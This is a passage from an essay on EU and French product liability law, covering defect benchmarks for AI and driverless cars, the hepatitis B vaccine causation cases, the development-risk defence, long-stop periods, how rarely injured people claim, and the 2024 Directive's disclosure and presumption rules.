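It is less clear whether *Krone* protects the maker of a chatbot that recommends three hours of horseradish. The chatbot is software and therefore a product, but the harm comes from a person acting on words. The maker can probably be liable, at least if it offers the chatbot as a source of medical advice, because the chatbot's training and design produced the bad advice, whereas a newspaper works equally well as a newspaper whatever its columnist writes. The contrary argument is that the outcome should not depend on whether a human or a machine wrote the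 same sentence. Courts have not yet had to decide this question under the new rules.

### Liability without a defect

Some existing rules avoid the problem. Under France's traffic accident law of 5 July 1985, people injured in an accident involving a motor vehicle can claim from its driver or keeper, and in practice from the insurer, without proving fault or a defect. A pedestrian loses the right to compensation for injuries only in extreme cases, such as inexcusable fault that was the sole cause of the accident. Borghetti called this regime "extra-strict" in the title of a 2018 article. In the example, it would compensate the victims of the two automated fleets and of the human drivers.

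Koch and colleagues note that regimes of this kind will continue to apply to fully autonomous cars, because it makes no difference whether a human or an AI was driving. They also ask why the victim of a self-driving car should have an easier claim than the victim of an ordinary one. French law avoids that inequality. The difficulty of proving a defect passes from the victim to the insurer, which has to show that the software was defective if it tries to recover its payment from the manufacturer. An insurer with thousands of claims on file can do this more easily than an injured cyclist.

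Outside road traffic, the response examines several other bases:

- **Strict liability of the keeper.** The person who controls a dangerous thing and benefits from it pays for the harm it causes. The response would consider this only for AI that is inherently dangerous, because most AI is not. French law already makes the keeper of a thing liable without fault, but it is often unclear who has control of a system that its developer updates remotely.
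- **A presumed breach of duty.** The response draws a parallel with animals, which can also act unpredictably despite training. In many countries, the keeper of a dog that bites has to prove that he took all reasonable precautions. The response thinks a similar presumption could work for AI, but wants courts to apply it cautiously.
- **Liability as if for an employee.** A hospital that would answer for a nurse's mistake should not escape by using a machine instead. The response endorses this. The machine's performance would have to match a human's until machines do better, and after that it would have to match comparable technology.
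- **Compensation funds.** The response mentions funds for particular sectors among the policies to weigh, but does not recommend them.

The rule for machines that replace employees brings back the careful-human benchmark that Borghetti had rejected for driverless cars. Seven people signed the response, so he may have accepted the benchmark as a compromise. The two positions are also closer than they look, because both automated fleets in the example outperform humans, so under the response they would be compared with each other.

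### Whether Borghetti changed his mind

In 2019, Borghetti doubted that defect was a suitable concept for AI, yet in *Taking EU Product Liability Law Seriously* (2023) he defended it as the general basis of product liability. In the later article, he was mostly asking a different question, which was what single rule should apply to all products. Someone can favour defect as that rule and still think that road accidents, or certain kinds of AI, need their own rules.

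The Institute's texts are consistent with this reading. According to the response, there is no "one size fits all" solution for AI, and the model directive expressly allows other laws that make the operator of a device strictly liable. The subtitle about new wine and old wineskins, also from 2023, gives little reason to think Borghetti had lost his doubts. He returned to the subject in 2025 with an article on AI and civil liability from a French perspective.

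As co-reporter for the Institute, Borghetti supported extending a defect-based regime to AI. This is in some tension with his 2019 argument, because none of the Institute's texts on defect specifies the benchmark whose absence had troubled him. The extension therefore doesn't answer that argument, but one can defend it on practical grounds. It gives victims of an obvious malfunction a claim they might otherwise lack, and leaving AI out would protect its makers better than the makers of ordinary products such as kettles.

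### Special rules for AI

The Commission also proposed a law specific to AI, the draft AI Liability Directive of September 2022, which covered claims based on fault. It would have allowed courts to order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If the claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, and the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output harmed her, and the defendant could have rebutted the presumption.

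Borghetti and his colleagues at the Institute asked why victims of AI should get a very complicated set of rules while victims of equally opaque technology got none. They preferred adding a chapter on breaches of safety law to the product liability directive, which would apply to any technology. In their example, a credit-scoring system turns down an unusually high number of creditworthy people, and 30% of the bank employees who should supervise it do not understand its limits. The EU's AI regulation would require the producer to correct this. If the producer failed to do so, a rejected applicant could claim her financial loss.

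Neither solution became law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement. The 2024 Directive has no such chapter. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a refused loan or a discriminatory hiring decision on its own. A rejected applicant has to rely on other law, much of it national.

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a July 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible to the victim. This would improve on the 2024 Directive because the victim would know whom to sue and would not need a benchmark for judging whether the system was defective. It would make the most difference in places such as hospitals, which have no equivalent of the French traffic law.

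The weak point is the category of high-risk AI. Koch and colleagues had already argued that a system in the high-risk class of the draft AI regulation is not necessarily dangerous enough to justify such far-reaching liability. Recruitment software, for example, is high-risk because it can discriminate, not because it can cause physical injury. Mayrhofer's *Product Liability in the Age of AI* proposes a narrower change, keeping defect as the general rule and adding "truly" strict liability for particularly dangerous products. This is closer to the response Borghetti signed. Mayrhofer's approach would cover a surgical robot more readily than a hiring tool, though legislators would still have to decide which products are dangerous enough.

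## Causation, defences and why few injured people claim

Someone who has proved a defect must still prove that it caused the injury. This is easy when a kettle handle comes off, but hard when the product is a medicine and the illness also affects people who never took it. *Causation in Hepatitis B. Vaccination Litigation in France* (Borghetti, 2016) examines this problem through a long series of lawsuits over multiple sclerosis.

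### The hepatitis B vaccine cases

France began a mass vaccination campaign against hepatitis B in July 1994, mainly for teenagers. Some of those vaccinated later developed multiple sclerosis or similar nerve diseases, and the health minister suspended the campaign in 1998. Doctors do not fully know what causes these diseases. In 2004 Hernán and colleagues found a significant association between vaccination in adults and the onset of such diseases within the next three years, but a World Health Organization committee rejected their evidence as insufficient. The other studies suggested there was no link but did not rule one out.

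Borghetti wants French lawyers to adopt the American distinction between general causation (whether a substance can cause an illness) and specific causation (whether it caused a particular patient's illness). American courts generally require proof of general causation first. Under the 1985 Directive, a claimant who proves that a vaccine made her ill must also link her illness to a defect in the vaccine.

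In 2003 the Cour de cassation overturned two judgments for claimants because science had not established that the vaccine could cause multiple sclerosis. In effect, it required proof of general causation. In 2007 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, was more generous in claims under public compensation schemes, which do not require proof of a defect. It presumed causation if the first symptoms appeared within about three months and there was no other known cause. The judge who prepared those cases gave no precise scientific reason for choosing three months.

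From May 2008, the Cour de cassation no longer let lower courts dismiss a claim merely because research had found no link. They had to consider whether the facts justified presuming causation. French judges may infer a fact from "serious, precise, and consistent" indications, and the Cour de cassation does not review how they weigh them. Results depended on which court heard the case. The Paris appeal court usually found no causation, while the Versailles appeal court readily found it if symptoms had followed quickly and nothing else explained them.

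A case that reached the Cour de cassation in 2009 shows what evidence could be enough to prove causation. A woman had her first symptoms less than two months after her last injection, neither she nor her family had any neurological history, and her doctor thought the link was obvious. The trial court in Lyon held that chronology alone proved nothing. The appeal court disagreed, and the Cour de cassation upheld its decision.

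Borghetti calls this reasoning pseudo-scientific. Ruling out other causes proves something only if all the possible causes are known. Timing is evidence only if one already assumes that the vaccine causes the disease and does so quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 million people are vaccinated and that 3 in 100,000 people develop multiple sclerosis each year whether or not they have the vaccine. About 100 of those vaccinated will develop the disease within two months of an injection by coincidence, and many of them could offer the evidence that succeeded in Lyon.

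If judges want to compensate people who cannot prove causation, Borghetti would rather they openly reversed the burden of proof, though he does not recommend that either. His logic is hard to fault. One objection to requiring proof of general causation is that claimants lose when nobody has done the research, and producers can afford research more easily than patients can. That objection has little force here, because several research teams had looked for a link.

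### What the EU Court allowed and forbade in 2017

The Cour de cassation eventually asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether such presumptions were compatible with the 1985 Directive. The case concerned Mr W, who fell ill in August 1999, soon after a course of injections, and died in 2011. According to the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *N. W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur MSD and Others* (2017), national courts may find both defect and causation without a scientific consensus. Timing, the absence of any personal or family history, and a significant number of reported cases may together be enough. The Court of Justice reasoned that requiring proof from medical research could make some claims impossible.

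It also held that a judge may find causation only after considering the producer's evidence and concluding that the vaccine is the most plausible explanation for the illness. Neither legislators nor courts may create a rule under which certain facts automatically establish causation. French civil courts therefore could not adopt the three-month rule for claims under the Directive.

The ruling accepted much of the evidence that Borghetti had criticised a year earlier. The number of reported cases helps only if the court compares it with the number expected by chance. The ruling also left the courts in Paris and Versailles free to keep disagreeing.

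### Who proves what under the development-risk defence

The producer has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect when it put the particular item into circulation. If a company launched a medicine in 1980 and sold the harmful box in 2005, it has to show that the knowledge available in 2005 was not enough to discover the defect.

Britain enacted the development risks defence in section 4(1)(e) of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, in wording that seemed more favourable to producers than the directive's. The defence applies if a producer of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission sued, arguing that this brought back a test of reasonable care. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), decided in 1997, the Court of Justice held that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge in existence, not on normal industry practice or what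 the particular producer knew.

However, the knowledge must have been accessible. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in Chinese in a local journal, and whose work a European producer could hardly be expected to read. The Commission lost because no British judgment had applied the Act in a way that conflicted with the Directive. In the 2001 English case on infected blood, the judge refused the defence because the risk of hepatitis C was known, even though no test could then identify the infected bags.

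France copied the Directive's wording more closely, but it does not allow the defence for parts of the human body or products made from them, such as blood. The background file for the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-1036 QPC* (2023) shows that the French statute of 1998 originally also denied the defence if a defect appeared within ten years and the producer failed to take suitable steps to prevent harm. Parliament repealed that rule in 2004, after *Commission v France*.

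Borghetti has written commentaries on three later French decisions:

- **Mediator (2017).** This diabetes drug, which doctors also prescribed for weight loss, damaged patients' heart valves. The Cour de cassation upheld the rejection of the defence. Chemically related drugs had been known to be dangerous since 1997, and Mediator had left the Swiss market in 1998, so the producer had good reason to investigate.
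- **The ruling of 5 May 2021.** The Cour de cassation accepted the defence for the first time. Borghetti considers the decision open to criticism because it concerned a manufacturing defect, and lawyers disagree about whether the defence covers such defects at all. A producer often knows that a few items will depart from the design, even if it cannot tell which.
- **The Constitutional Council's decision of 10 March 2023.** The challenge was that barring the defence for human-body products breached the principle of equality before the law. The Council upheld the bar.

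### Whether to keep the defence

Producers give two main reasons for keeping the defence: insurers cannot price an unforeseeable risk, and firms may hold back new medicines or technologies if they have to pay for dangers that science could not have revealed. Borghetti replies that insurers never foresee a particular design defect anyway, or they would refuse to cover it. He also doubts that such a remote risk affects decisions about new products, and notes that governments found ways to protect the makers of Covid-19 vaccines from liability.

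His reply on insurance is incomplete. An undiscoverable design defect can affect every item a company has sold, so thousands of claims may arrive together, which is harder to insure against than a steady flow of claims over individual faulty items. But discoverable design defects pose the same problem, and insurers already cover them.

Courts have rarely accepted the defence anywhere in the EU, so abolishing it would cost producers little and directly help few claimants. Borghetti would still abolish it, mainly because he thinks this would shorten disputes. French defendants often raise the defence without success, and they can use it to discourage people from suing.

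The 2024 Directive keeps the development risk defence. The producer must show that the defect was undiscoverable when it placed the product on the market and for as long as the product remained under its control. Member states may keep existing exclusions from the defence, such as the French rule on blood, and may add new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies them. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have removed the option to exclude the defence.

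### Long-stop periods and slowly developing illness

Borghetti considers the ten-year long-stop period even more harmful than the development-risk defence. If he could abolish only one, he would abolish the long-stop period for bodily injury. A medicine whose side effects take 15 years to appear is in practice immune from claims under the 1985 Directive. Courts already judge a product by the safety standards of the date it was put into circulation, so the long-stop period is not needed to account for rising standards, which is its official justification.

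The industry's stronger argument is that insurers need to know when their exposure ends. Borghetti answers that many policies cover claims reported during the policy period, whenever the harm occurred, and that French producers could get insurance before France had any long-stop periods. He also relies on *Howald Moor v Switzerland* (2014), in which the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to a fair trial after a ten-year limit had expired before the victim, who had worked with asbestos, could have known he was ill. Borghetti has no doubt that the long-stop period could lead to the same violation.

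The Court of Justice considered the point in *LF v Sanofi Pasteur* (C-338/24). The claimant was vaccinated against diphtheria and other diseases on 20 March 2003 (Dilworth, 2026, *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD*). According to the Court's press release, an expert found in September 2016 that her condition had stabilised, and that the evidence did not show that the vaccine had caused it. The long-stop period had ended more than three years earlier. In 2023 the Cour de cassation held that, for a progressive injury, the time limit for suing starts to run only when the damage stabilises.

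The Advocate General agreed about the three-year period. EU Law Analysis (2025) also quotes her concern that the long-stop period could deprive some people of access to a court. In its judgment of 26 March 2026, the Court did not follow her on either point. According to Linklaters' *CJEU clarifies time limits under the EU Product Liability Directive*, the Court held that the three years run from when the claimant knew, or should have known, the relevant facts, even if her illness is still getting worse. The long-stop period is valid, and a claimant can interrupt it by starting proceedings early, for instance by seeking only a declaration of liability.

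That suggestion helps someone who already has symptoms and knows enough to sue. It does not help a person whose illness appears in year 12, the situation that most concerned Borghetti. That person may still have a fault-based claim, since William Fry's *Sanofi Pasteur SA* notes that the judgment allows fault-based claims alongside claims under the Directive.

The 2024 Directive keeps the ten-year period but extends it to 25 years if a hidden injury prevented the claimant from suing in time. The 2022 proposal offered 15 years, which Borghetti thought too short. The 25-year period would cover many side effects of medicines, but not all of the later health problems of people exposed to thalidomide before birth. It may not help someone like LF either, if her symptoms began early enough for her to have sued within ten years.

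### How often injured people claim

These rules matter only if people use them, and Borghetti thinks few do. His evidence is a mixture of counted figures and guesses.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 547 court cases in the EU, 2000–2016 | Consultants counted them in databases for the Commission's 2018 evaluation |
| 21 cases against a defendant in another member state, 4 against one outside the EU | The same count |
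| 92 French appeal judgments in 2022 | Borghetti's own database search |
| 6,735 French civil claims over traffic accidents in 2010 | Justice ministry statistics |
| About 600 French product claims a year | His estimate from the appeal judgments and an appeal rate of about 15% |
| Over 1.5 million EU accidents a year from defective products | His assumption that defects cause one in ten product injuries, applied to American figures and adjusted for population |
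| Over 100,000 such accidents a year in France | His assumption, based on France's share of the EU population |

Borghetti himself says the accident figure has no scientific value. The 547 cases are also an undercount, because the consultants' databases left out first-instance judgments for France, and no database includes most settlements. The evaluation reported that 32% of cases end in court, which would imply about 1,700 claims over 17 years. Borghetti finds 32% implausibly high and cites an estimate of about 1% for England and Wales. If 1% were right everywhere, there would have been nearly 55,000 claims.

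Dividing 600 claims by 100,000 product accidents gives a French claim rate of 0.6%. For traffic, Borghetti divides 6,735 claims by an average of 76,000 injury accidents a year, which gives nearly 9%. The comparison is uneven because he estimates the number of product accidents from American figures, which include many injuries too minor to justify a lawsuit. He also counted only appeals in which someone invoked the rules that implement the Directive, which leaves out claims based solely on a seller's warranty. Even so, the two rates would match only if defective products caused fewer than 7,000 accidents a year in France. His conclusion that people rarely use the Directive seems safe, though the exact rate is unknown.

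Many of the reasons why few injured people claim have nothing to do with defect or causation. People may not realise that a product made them ill, and public health insurance pays for much of their treatment. Companies have lawyers and experience of litigation, while most claimants go to court only once in their lives. The Commission nevertheless concluded in 2018 that the Directive was working well, relying largely on a survey in which 80% of respondents were businesses, their associations or insurers' associations.

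### Suing the shop or the platform

Borghetti is most troubled that only 21 cases were cross-border. Someone in France who is burned by a Portuguese kettle can sue its maker in a French court, but almost nobody does this. He infers that many foreign producers are effectively immune from liability. The figure may exaggerate the problem, since a case counts as domestic if the defendant is a French importer or a French company that put its brand on the kettle.

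Borghetti proposes letting injured people sue the supplier in every case, even if they know who made the product. Denmark and France had such rules before the Court of Justice ruled against them. The supplier is usually nearby, and it can recover its money from the manufacturer or stop selling the product. The Court objected that this leads to two lawsuits instead of one, but Borghetti points out that the likely alternative is no lawsuit at all. A harder problem is that injured people most need to sue the supplier when the manufacturer is out of reach, and then the supplier may not recover its money either.

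Borghetti would apply the same rule to online platforms. In a 2020 study by the consumer organisation BEUC, 66% of 250 products bought from online marketplaces failed EU safety rules, although BEUC had chosen types of product that were likely to be risky. California's Court of Appeal held in *Bolger* (2020) and *Loomis* (2021) that Amazon could be strictly liable for products that other companies sold through its site. Borghetti adds that platforms can demand proof that a product meets safety rules before they market it, and can ban products that turn out to be defective. This point is hard to reconcile with his view that liability rules barely influence business decisions. His argument that people need a defendant they can reach is stronger, because it does not depend on deterrence.

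The 2024 Directive does not adopt this remedy. A shop is still liable only if the claimant cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. A platform is liable on similar terms, but only if an ordinary consumer would think the platform, or someone it controls, was supplying the product. Most platforms can avoid this liability by naming the seller clearly.

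The Directive adds companies that store, pack or dispatch goods to those who can be held liable. If Amazon handles a kettle for a Chinese seller with no importer or representative in the EU, the injured person can sue Amazon. If the seller posts the kettle itself, she probably cannot. The same gap could affect someone harmed by a health app from a developer outside the EU, because apps don't need to be stored or packed.

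### Proving what an AI system did

A cyclist hit by a driverless car doesn't know what its software detected or why it braked late, and the manufacturer holds the records. Under the 2024 Directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, and the court can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.

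The court presumes that the car was defective if the manufacturer does not comply, if the car did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the accident. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect.

A further presumption covers cases that remain excessively difficult to prove because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. Examples in the recitals are the link between a medicine and an illness, and claims that would require explaining how an AI system works internally. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

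Borghetti thought the proposed versions of these rules were a step in the right direction, because they helped claimants while normally leaving them the burden of proof. The rules do not remove his objection to the vaccine judgments, because a court could still repeat the reasoning he criticised by treating timing as proof that a link is likely.

Causation can be easier to test in AI claims than in vaccine claims. An expert who has the car's recorded data and the version of the software it was running can replay the accident many times and test whether a different version would have braked sooner, but no one can test how a vaccinated patient would have fared without the injection. The expert cannot do this if the manufacturer did not keep the data or the system has changed since. A replay also cannot show how safe the car should have been, so the cyclist still needs a benchmark to show that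 a defect is likely.

The manufacturer might then argue that nobody could have predicted the behaviour. Borghetti answers that unpredictability is a typical risk of a self-learning product, so whoever sells it should bear that risk. The English blood case supports him by analogy, since the producers knew that some bags would be infected but could not tell which. A manufacturer could respond that general awareness that AI makes mistakes is too vague to make each particular defect discoverable. Courts have yet to decide between these views under the 2024 Directive.

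The defence is probably weakest for products that the manufacturer keeps updating. If reports from other cars reveal the braking problem in March and the cyclist is hit in June, the manufacturer cannot rely on what was known when it sold the car. An update that substantially modifies the product also starts a new ten-year long-stop period. A developer that sells a system and gives up all control over it has a better chance of using the defence, even if the system keeps learning.
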